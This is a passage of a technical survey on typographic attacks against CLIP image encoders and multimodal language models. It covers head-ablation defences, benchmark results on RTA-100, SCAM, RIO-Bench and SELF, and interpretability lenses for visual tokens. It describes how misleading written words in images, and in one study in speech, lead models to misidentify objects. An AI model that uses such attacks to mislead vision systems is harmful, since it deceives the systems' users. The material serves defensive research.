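This is the attention to a token multiplied by the distance between its content and the head's output. Liu and colleagues' score matches this formula only approximately, because they compute the ratio for each direction before averaging. Their method comes close to a version of the typographic attention score that gives more weight to patches with distinctive content. The formula also explains why the random draws hardly matter. For ViT-B/16, four random seeds gave the same accuracy to one decimal place on every benchmark.

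On RTA-100, the intervention raised ViT-H/14's accuracy from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the share of images that the encoder labelled with the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. The table gives averages over five encoders. Liu and colleagues made IN-100-Text by using an image editor to add wrong class names to images as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and similar objects.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
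|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, small data sample | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | not tested | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

Scoring content as well as attention clearly helps on average, though it lowers accuracy on clean images by about half a point. It doesn't help every encoder. For ViT-L/14, the published version of Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 (71.0% against 68.9%) and on PAINT (76.4% against 68.9%). PAINT and Disentangling are so small that a single image changes the score by between half a point and a full point.

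On ViT-H/14, thresholds that selected 24 heads and 15 heads gave almost the same accuracy on RTA-100, about 76%. Accuracy fell to 66.5% with only 4 heads, which suggests that more than a handful of heads pass on written words.

In November, the same group replaced the random directions with a sparse dictionary for each head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also introduced a second way to recognise reading heads, which doesn't require adding text to images. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it and measured how similar those images are. Features for objects respond to images that look alike, while features for writing respond to images with little in common apart from the text. In the late layers, heads with low similarity also tended to have high text attribution, so the two measures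 largely identify the same heads.

The dictionaries did not improve the defence. Selecting heads by text attribution gave averages of 70.8% on RTA-100 and 71.6% on PAINT, slightly below the July results with random directions. The comparison is rough because the two papers report somewhat different baselines, but it gives no sign that learned features find better heads.

The more useful change was to suppress a head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually large. Liu and colleagues measure the mean and standard deviation of the contribution's length on clean images, then switch the head off when the length for a new image exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations. For heads selected by image similarity, this reduced the average loss on clean images from 1.0 points to 0.2. It also reduced robustness somewhat, as RTA-100 accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

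### When the writing matters

All these benchmarks count the object as the right answer and the word as a distraction. This makes sense for an apple with a false label, but less so for a road sign, a medicine bottle or a scanned form, where the writing is often the most important thing in the picture. Even SCAM's objects include a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, which are identified partly by their text.

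Hufe and colleagues measured the loss of reading ability with IIIT5K, a test in which the encoder has to match a picture of a word to the right entry in a list. With the shorter of two lists, Dyslexify lowered ViT-L's accuracy from 65.8% to 35.5% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by less than half a point for both encoders, so it does not reveal this damage. The encoders can still recognise many words, which is consistent with the attacks that still succeed. Hufe and colleagues advise against using these models where reading is useful.

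An encoder that mostly ignores text is acceptable for a fixed task in which writing should never affect the answer. Classifying skin lesions may be such a task, but the exception is narrow even within medical imaging. X-rays often carry markers such as "R" for the patient's right side, and an encoder that ignored them could lose the information about which side is shown. An encoder that mostly ignores text would lose too much for a general assistant, which has to read menus as well as describe photographs.

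Suppressing heads only when they respond strongly doesn't solve this problem, because they also respond strongly to useful text. Blurring has the same limitation. Whether text is useful or misleading usually depends on the user's question, which the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 doesn't receive. *QuISE* (2026) proposes a defence for complete multimodal systems that edits only the text irrelevant to the question.

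Another, more basic obstacle for LLaVA-1.5 is that Dyslexify changes only the class token. Information about the written word can still reach the projector through the patch tokens, even when CLIP's classification no longer follows the word.

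## Whether typographic attacks carry over to multimodal language models

Suppose a multimodal language model receives an image of a clock beside a note that reads "taxi" and identifies the clock as a taxi. One explanation is that the encoder overwrote the information about the clock, so the visual tokens no longer show what the object is. The other is that the visual tokens contain information about both the clock and the word, and the language backbone selects the word.

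If overwriting is the cause, no change to the backbone can recover the object, because the backbone receives the image only through the encoder, but a more robust encoder should help. If selection is the cause, the same visual tokens can lead to the right answer when researchers change the backbone, its training or the prompt, and a new encoder may make little difference. Both explanations can be partly right, for instance if the encoder weakens the traces of the object and a poor backbone then fails to use them.

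*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) confirmed that typographic attacks work on leading multimodal models, but researchers have disagreed about where the fault lies. Westerhoff and colleagues cite the paper for the view that the encoders function properly and the fault is in how the system aligns images with language. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) still described the location of the interference as unclear.

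### SCAM's results for complete systems

Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve multimodal language models on SCAM, their dataset of photographs of objects beside handwritten sticky notes. They asked each model what entity the image depicted and told it to answer with a single letter. The object and the written word were options (a) and (b), so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Loss in points |
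|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama-3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
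| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

All four LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder, which on its own chose the object in only 33.9% of these photographs. If the encoder had erased the object from the visual tokens in all the others, a backbone that guessed between object and word on those would reach about 67%, but the 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 reached 84.9%. The patch tokens can therefore still contain information about the object when the image vector is closer to the word.

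This comparison is imperfect because LLaVA-1.6's training can also update the encoder, and the 34B version's backbone comes from a different family than the 13B version's. Gemma 3 allows a better comparison because its three sizes share one encoder. They scored 58.1%, 52.0% and 81.7%.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger backbones make a system more robust, but the trend is uneven. LLaVA-1.6 was no more robust at 13B than at 7B, and the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the encoders for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so either the encoder or the backbone could be responsible for these models' good scores.

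Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the encoders cause the weak results of the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models. This explanation fits LLaVA better than Gemma, whose encoder belongs to the SigLIP family. Public SigLIP encoders of about the same size scored 84% to 89% on SCAM on their own, far above the 52.0% of Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is inexact because Google trained Gemma's encoder further, but with a gap this large, the problem is probably outside the encoder.

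All these scores measure a forced preference between two options, and a model might do better or worse when it can answer freely. The prompt gives the backbone the attack word a second time, as a possible answer, and rules out the natural reply that the picture shows a clock and a note. Westerhoff and colleagues also tried adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks," but it made little difference.

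### Replacing LLaVA's encoder

If overwriting explained LLaVA's failures, LLaVA should resist the attack when its encoder does. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this in an appendix by training a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B with a CLIPA encoder, which has nearly the same architecture and resolution as OpenAI's but was trained on different data with a different procedure. They otherwise followed LLaVA's original recipe closely.

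| Encoder | Alone, word covered | Alone, handwritten word | In LLaVA-1.5, word covered | In LLaVA-1.5, handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 97.2% | 54.7% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.6% | 74.8% | 89.7% | 45.5% |

The new encoder's 41-point advantage disappeared inside LLaVA. The handwritten word lowered the original system's score by 42.5 points and the new one's by 44.2. On two other sets of attacked photographs, the two versions scored about the same, with 52.7% for the original and 53.6% for the new one on PAINT, and 48.3% and 47.3% on RTA-100.

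The experiment has a serious confound, because the new LLaVA was worse in general. It scored 7.5 points lower on photographs without a legible word and about 4 points lower on MMBench, a broad test of multimodal ability. Westerhoff and colleagues tried only one small backbone and two encoders, and they did not tune the training settings. LLaVA's developers had worked out the training recipe for OpenAI's encoder, and it may suit CLIPA less well.

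Other evidence, however, shows that the encoder can matter. Malik and colleagues, whom Westerhoff and colleagues cite, gave LLaVA an encoder with adversarial pretraining, meaning it had been trained on images altered to fool it. This made the system more robust to several attacks, including a typographic one. Still, an encoder's score as a classifier is a poor guide to how its patch tokens will behave in a complete system.

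### Switching off text-reading heads

A more targeted test removes only the attention heads in the encoder that transmit writing and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Liu and colleagues had used text attribution to find such heads in CLIP, and they adapted the method to the encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. Many multimodal systems have no class token, so they measured each head's attribution from the first visual token, at the top left of the image. They also couldn't redirect the class token's attention, so they replaced the selected heads' outputs with zeros.

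They evaluated the result on RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built in *Read or Ignore?* from photographs of scenes with text in them. Each of its 3,166 test images comes with one question about an object, one about the text, and versions with a misleading word added. The object question offers four options, and the added word is always one of the three wrong ones. Attacks come in three levels, depending on how closely the added word is related to the right answer. The table gives accuracy on attacked object questions, averaged over the levels.

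| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 1.5 |

For CLIP classifiers on RTA-100, the same group's interventions improved results by 12 to 23 points. The average gains here are tiny but never negative, which suggests a real effect. Waseda and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL 8B at 72.4% on these attacks without a defence, so the two groups' baselines differ by more than the improvement from the intervention.

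Averaged over five CLIP encoders, the intervention removed 37% of the errors on RTA-100, but in Qwen3-VL 8B it removed about 5% of the errors on RIO-Bench. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this difference, because both figures are shares of the errors each model made without the intervention. The difference could still come partly from the benchmarks, since a classifier chooses among 100 class names on RTA-100 and a language model chooses among four options on RIO-Bench. Running the CLIP classifiers on RIO-Bench's questions would show how much that matters.

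A more likely reason is that multimodal systems use patch tokens. In a CLIP classifier, the written word affects the label only through the heads that copy it to the class token. A multimodal language model directly receives the tokens for the patches that show the note, so it may still be able to read the word when those heads are switched off.

The method may also have picked the wrong heads. Liu and colleagues expected the top-left token to hold a summary of the whole image, as high-norm tokens can. But high-norm tokens lie mostly on uniform background, which is not always in the top-left corner.

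Another possible reason is that further training of Qwen3-VL's encoder, together with the backbone, spread reading over more heads. The ablation doesn't separate this from the effect of patch tokens. The same test on LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder keeps OpenAI's original weights, could separate the two, but LLaVA-1.5 was not among the seven models.

### Training the backbone and leaving the encoder alone

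The remaining possibility is that the choice between word and object happens mainly in the language model backbone. Waseda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned models on 16,000 RIO-Bench examples, half with object questions and half with text questions, all with misleading words in the image. They trained only the encoder, only the language model, or both, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed.

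| Model | Part trained | Object, no attack | Object, attacked | Text, no attack | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | none | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| | encoder | 90.8% | 83.8% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| | language model | 97.2% | 97.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| | both | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | none | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| | encoder | 96.9% | 62.3% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
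| | language model | 97.9% | 98.5% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| | both | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

Training the language model without changing the encoder raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about objects in attacked images from 65.9% to 98.5%. The visual tokens must therefore have already contained enough information to identify the object in nearly all these images. The model also kept most of its ability to read, so it had not simply learned to ignore writing.

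Part of the gain may come from a shortcut. The misleading word is always a wrong option, so a model can learn to rule out whichever option appears in the picture. Two trained models scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests they use this shortcut. With both parts trained, Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.2% on the hardest attacks, where the word names the most confusable alternative, and 98.0% with no attack. On Typo-D, an older benchmark with two options per question, the trained LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 91.7% on attacked images and 86.3% on clean ones.

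Still, ruling out one of four options leaves three, and the model has to recognise the object to choose among them. If LLaVA-1.5's 2.2% error rate came entirely from blind guesses among three options, the model would have failed to recognise the object in only about 3% of images. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the scene can help a model guess. Results on open questions, which list no options, also suggest that models recognise the object. The score for these questions adds credit for naming a correct object and subtracts it for naming the attack word. On attacked images, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 26.0 to 53.9 after training both parts, not far from its score of 59.6 on clean images before training.

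The failure of encoder training is weaker evidence. For Qwen2.5-VL, three of the four scores stayed exactly the same after training, so the training may have barely changed the encoder's output. A longer run or different settings might have had a larger effect.

### Changing the prompt or the written word

In these systems, the encoder doesn't receive the question, so if a different prompt corrects a wrong answer about an image, the visual tokens must have already represented the object. One baseline in *QuISE*, the August 2026 paper on editing misleading text, first asks the model to inspect the image for suspicious text or logos, then repeats the question with the result of that inspection. On SCAM, this raised InternVL3.5 8B's accuracy from 78.7% to 89.4% with handwritten words and from 67.6% to 91.0% with digital ones. At least for InternVL3.5, then, the visual tokens represented the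 object in many of the failures. The method isn't a dependable defence, since LLaVA-OneVision 8B fell from 92.9% to 86.9% on the handwritten photographs.

In the same paper, researchers replaced the misleading text in 1,810 attacked images with other text that either could or could not serve as an answer to the question. When it could not, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision answered almost as accurately as on clean images, and it hardly mattered whether the text fitted the scene. The mere presence of text therefore doesn't erase the object. The test is less decisive about selection, because it changes the word but not the question. An encoder might conceivably lose a blue cloth beside the word "red" but keep it beside an abstract noun.

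SCAM makes some systems look safer than they are because the words on its notes are unrelated to the question. The SELF benchmark instead uses misleading text that a multimodal model wrote to suit the image.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SELF | SELF after editing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 17.1% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 4.5% | 39.2% |
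| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 54.8% | 76.7% |

SELF's questions may be harder, so the attack may not explain all of the difference between the first two columns. The last column shows that it explains much of it. Almost none of the sticky notes in SCAM misled GPT-4.1 mini, but its score on SELF rose 22 points when the misleading text was replaced.

### Tests on models from 2026

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested six recent closed models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude families. They made 300 images that overlay two texts letter by letter, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten human participants read both texts completely in 96.0% of the images. When asked simply to transcribe all the text, the models got the outlined text exactly right in 80% to 99% of the images but never got the shaded text right. When a second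 prompt explained the two layers and told the models to attend only to the shading, no model got the shaded text right in more than 1% of the images.

When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels on a side, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases. The models can therefore recognise the blurred letters, but not when sharp ones are present. This test involves only reading, with no object to name, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the encoders. Still, the results differ from those for the sticky notes in that detailed instructions did not help but shrinking the images did, as one would expect if the encoder passed on too little of the shaded layer. It probably passed on some of it, because the models sometimes got a few of the shaded letters right and made up the rest.

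Misleading speech, unlike misleading text in an image, can't affect a model through its vision encoder. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added misleading spoken words to videos and left the pictures unchanged. On the WorldSense benchmark, the share of answers that matched the attacker's target rose from 14.4% to 61.4% for Qwen3-Omni 30B and from 9.5% to 43.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Speech is often legitimate evidence about a video, so following it isn't always unreasonable. But the result shows that misleading words can override intact visual information after encoding.

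### How much the encoder explains

When a word is written beside an object, selection by the backbone explains most of the errors in the models that researchers have examined closely. On RIO-Bench, training only the language model removed more than 90% of the errors on attacked object questions in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, so overwriting can explain few of them. But the benchmark uses fairly small lettering, and in SCAM larger notes did more damage to CLIP-style encoders. Overwriting could explain a larger share of the errors when the writing fills much of the picture or covers the object.

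The encoder still contributes to these errors, because the backbone can only pick a word that the encoder has made legible. The encoder may also weaken the representation of the object enough to change the answer when the choice is close. To measure this, researchers could take the images that a system gets wrong and train a linear probe to identify the object from the patch tokens. If the probe were as accurate on these images as on the same scenes with the word covered, the encoder would not have detectably weakened the object's representation.

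## What the projector hands to the language model

On RIO-Bench, training only the language model corrected most typographic errors, so the visual tokens must already have contained enough information to identify the objects, though not necessarily in a form that resembles words. Text enters a language model as rows of a table that has one vector for each vocabulary item, but a visual token can be any vector of the same width. The projector might translate a patch of a dog into a vector near the row for "dog", or it might encode the patch's contents in another form that the language model's later layers connect with words.

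Researchers disagree about which of these happens. The answer affects how far they can use words to label visual tokens, for example to interpret a direction that a backdoor adds to them. Much of the disagreement is about which vectors to compare the tokens with.

### Three lenses

A lens scores a list of candidate descriptions against a vector *h* and returns the few with the highest scores. The simplest lens uses the rows of the input table as candidates. If $e_v$ is the row for vocabulary item *v*, the score is the cosine similarity

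$$s_{\mathrm{in}}(v)=\frac{h\cdot e_v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}$$

Krojer and colleagues call this EmbeddingLens, and Fan and colleagues use the same comparison under the name EmbedLens.

The logit lens uses the table at the other end of the backbone. To choose the next word, a language model takes the dot product of its final vector with an output vector $u_v$ for every vocabulary item. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from any layer:

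$$s_{\mathrm{out}}(v)=u_v\cdot h$$

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, uses words in context as candidates. The backbone first processes a large collection of sentences as ordinary text, and the researchers store the vectors that it computes along the way. With $r_{j,t}^{(m)}$ as the vector for token *t* of sentence *j* after layer *m*, the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{ctx}}(j,t,m)=\frac{h\cdot r_{j,t}^{(m)}}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r_{j,t}^{(m)}\rVert}$$

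Suppose a patch shows part of a clock tower, and the collection includes the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". The word "clocks" has the same vector in the input table whatever the sentence. After a few layers, attention has mixed in the words before it, so the stored vector represents gold clocks on a stone tower. LatentLens compares the patch's visual token with this vector and millions of others. If this one is the closest, the lens returns the caption with "clocks" marked as the match.

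The stored sentence also helps with rare words. The vocabulary splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", so the older lenses can return only a fragment, while LatentLens can restore the whole word from the caption. In a check of 50 interpretable matches, Krojer and colleagues found that the words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases and made it misleading in 8%.

The logit lens has a different problem, because it uses vectors meant for predicting the next word. For one token in a picture of written text, LatentLens returned "couch", the word in the image, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

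### LatentLens on fifteen models

Krojer and colleagues presented LatentLens at ICML 2026. They built nine models by connecting each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) to each of three backbones (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B), training only the projector, a three-layer MLP. They also tested six publicly available models. The sentences came from Visual Genome, which contains about three million short descriptions of regions in photographs.

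For each of the nine models and each layer tested, the team sampled 100 patches from 100 images. GPT-5 judged each patch, given the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five best words from one lens. It could label a word concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to the contents of the box) or global (present elsewhere in the image). A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fitted any of these categories. The team left out the captions the words came from because full captions sometimes led GPT-5 to invent connections.

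The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves to check the judge, which agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

$$\kappa=\frac{p-p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Here *p* is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. Solving for $p_c$ from the two reported numbers gives about 0.51. The judge's agreement was therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect, which is respectable, but any one model's score could still be off by several points.

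Across all 15 models and all layers, LatentLens made an average of 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the input-embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. In the nine controlled models, its share was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the input. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine and reached 60% to 80% only near the end of the OLMo models.

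Results varied more across the six public models. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, but 55% to 62% on LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B, and only 33% to 35% on LLaVA-1.6 34B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B. Krojer and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but size alone can't explain the low scores, since Molmo-72B is the largest of the six.

For LLaVA-1.5, part of the reason may be that many visual tokens carry little information about the image. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of the tokens are nearly the same in every image and match only punctuation and word fragments. Deleting these "dead" tokens raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. They estimate that about 60% of the tokens carry information specific to the image. This is close to the share that LatentLens can interpret, but no one has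 checked whether the two groups contain the same tokens.

### How much of the score comes from the captions

LatentLens has far more candidates than the older lenses, which could give it an unfair advantage. Krojer and colleagues tested this on three models by shrinking the collection of stored vectors. The average fell from 72% to 67% with 1% of the vectors, and to 58% with 0.1%. The full collection holds about 2.5 million vectors for each of eight layers, so 0.1% leaves only about 20,000 in total. The number of candidates therefore accounts for little of the lead.

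The content of the captions is a more serious concern. Every sentence in Visual Genome describes something visible, whereas a vocabulary also contains fragments, punctuation and words for things no photograph could show. Even a poor match from the captions is therefore more likely to suit a picture than one from a vocabulary. One of the team's experiments suggests that this matters. They trained a projector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. About 38% of the tokens still counted as interpretable under LatentLens, compared with 72% after training on captions, but the matches were a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

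Generic words can therefore produce a substantial score without revealing what is in the patch. But they don't guarantee a high score, since a projector trained on only 800 examples scored 12%. Restricting the older lenses to words from the same captions would make the comparison fairer.

Adding a learned correction did not much improve the logit lens's results. Tuned Lens applies a small linear adjustment at each layer, trained to make the intermediate vector predict the model's final output. It lowered the interpretable share from 34% to 25% for OLMo with CLIP, and raised it from 7% to 9% for LLaMA3 with SigLIP. LatentLens reached 62% for LLaMA3 with SigLIP.

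The result also depends little on the projector's design. With OLMo and CLIP, replacing the MLP with a single matrix changed the score by 0.2 points, and training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5. A different random seed barely changed the score, but on average only half of each token's five nearest words stayed the same. Different projectors can evidently produce equally readable tokens whose nearest words differ for the same patch.

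### Visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can compare a visual token from one layer with text from any stored layer. For visual tokens at the input of OLMo with SigLIP, most of the nearest text vectors came from layer 8, not from the earliest layers as Krojer and colleagues had expected. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer supplied the visual token. The team calls this the Mid-Layer Leap. All six public models show it, although in Qwen2-VL the jump is only to layer 4.

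A likely reason is that the encoder has already done for the image what the backbone's early layers do for text. A word enters the backbone without any information about the rest of its sentence, and attention adds that information layer by layer. A patch token already contains information about the rest of the image when it leaves the encoder, so it is more like a word in context than a word on its own.

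The backbone's early layers also change visual tokens much less than they change text tokens. In the nine controlled models, a visual token often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its input vector until the middle layers, while a text token often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. This is partly because the vectors for visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as those for text tokens. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a token vector of length 10, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 10/√200, or 0.71. If the token vector has length 1,000, the similarity is 0.99995.

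Fan and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5 needs its early layers to process visual tokens by training versions in which the tokens skipped those layers. The original model's average score was 52.7, compared with 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The early layers therefore contribute little to visual tokens on these benchmarks. This fits the Mid-Layer Leap, but the early layers would also be dispensable if they barely changed the tokens, whatever the tokens resembled.

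Fan and colleagues also multiplied the visual tokens by 0.01 before they entered the backbone. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. They conclude that the projector gives the tokens large norms so that they pass through the early layers intact. But the backbone had never processed visual tokens with such small norms, which alone could explain the poorer image understanding.

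### The case for translation inside the backbone

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system that connects BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. The connection is a single linear layer, which was trained on captioned images while both models stayed frozen.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), researchers took every visual token from 1,000 photographs and found the five nearest vocabulary items in the language model's input table. They scored these words with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well text fits an image. The words averaged 19.17, no better than the 19.22 for random vectors, while nouns from human descriptions averaged 27.89. For one patch of a snowboarder photograph in the paper's supplement, the nearest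 items were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets".

GPT-J nevertheless captioned such images competently. To find where the words came from, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each MLP neuron *k* a score for the first noun *c* in the caption:

$$g_{k,c}=Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

$Z_k$ is the neuron's value before its nonlinear function, and $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun. The product is large when the neuron is strongly active and the noun's score is sensitive to it. The researchers then applied the output table to the vector that each high-scoring neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 14 responds to patches showing horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

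Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for an image, about 1.4% of those in the model, reduced the noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons in the same layers had little effect. This is strong causal evidence that neurons inside the backbone help turn visual input into words. It doesn't show that the input lacked meaning, because a neuron can respond to patches of horses only if something in the patches' vectors distinguishes them from other patches.

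*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, by Neo and colleagues, is another main source for the view that meaning emerges late. When they applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens became more readable in later layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA in which tokens on a plate yield nothing informative in the early layers but yield "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. These tokens come before the question in the sequence and can't attend to it, so the words must come from the image alone.

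Neo and colleagues also ran an experiment without a lens. Before the backbone processed the image, they replaced the visual tokens for a small object and its immediate surroundings, 33 tokens on average, with an average token. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it and got 87% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong. When they replaced the three or so high-norm tokens instead, these figures were only 5% and 3%. Information about an object is therefore concentrated at the object's location when it enters the backbone, even though the logit lens can't decode it there.

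### A linear map read with sparse autoencoders

The logit lens is poorly suited to early layers, whose vectors don't yet resemble those that predict words. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) therefore used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text at every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b. They trained only a linear map connecting a CLIP encoder to the model's instruction-tuned version. Because the language model couldn't adapt to images, its text features remained a valid reference.

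At each layer, the team measured the average reconstruction error for the visual tokens. A low error means that features learned from text can reproduce those tokens. The team also measured the share of features that were active, since text normally activates only a few. To test whether the features' meanings fit the images, they first removed features that were active on too many images or texts to be informative. They then took the three most active remaining features for each of 1,000 images and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture.

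All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with language features in the earlier layers and fully map onto them only in the middle to late layers.

The reconstruction error is weak support for this because it grows with the length of the vectors. If the autoencoder misses the same proportion of two vectors and one is ten times as long, the longer vector's squared error is 100 times as large. Long visual tokens could therefore give a high error in early layers regardless of what they represent. The test with feature descriptions is better evidence, but it uses only the three strongest features in the whole image, and a few tokens with extreme values could supply all three.

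### Images made to match a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute the conclusions of both Venhoff and Neo. They start from a word and construct an image for it. For the word *w* and a layer *l*, they take the backbone's vector for the word and subtract the average vector $b_l$ of 100 other words, which leaves what is distinctive about *w*. They treat the image similarly, by subtracting the average vector of a plain grey picture and combining the patches into one vector $p_l(I)$. Then they adjust the pixels of image *I* to maximise

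$$\cos\big(p_l(I),\ a_l(w)-b_l\big)$$

where $a_l(w)$ is the word's original vector. Such a search could produce meaningless patterns that happen to exploit this one model. The team therefore showed the finished images to GPT-5, which had played no part in making them, and asked what they depicted.

In Gemma 3 4B, images made at layer 1 were recognisable for more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and half of the activities. These figures come from questions that named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?". Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Images for famous people and nationalities were not recognisable at any layer. Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because a failure may only mean that the search missed a recognisable image.

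The method shows that some image can match a word's direction, but not that ordinary photographs do. A smaller test on photographs of apples and oranges provides some evidence that they do. From the first layers on, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were each more similar to pictures of their own fruit than to pictures of the other. Around layers 15 to 22 of Gemma 3, both word vectors were more similar to random noise than to either fruit, and the constructed images also became unrecognisable. InternVL 3 showed neither problem, so this failure in the middle layers appears specific to Gemma 3.

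### What training puts into the projector

In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the projector learns new visual concepts when a model specialises, as one might expect if it translated images into words. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on leaf diseases, textures, skin diseases and photographs of humanitarian crises, training either the projector alone or the projector and backbone together. They then trained a separate small classifier on the projector's output to see how easily it could identify the categories. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect classification.

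| Task | What was scored | Before tuning | Projector tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | classifier on projector output | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Textures | classifier on projector output | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Skin diseases | classifier on projector output | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
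| Humanitarian | classifier on projector output | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
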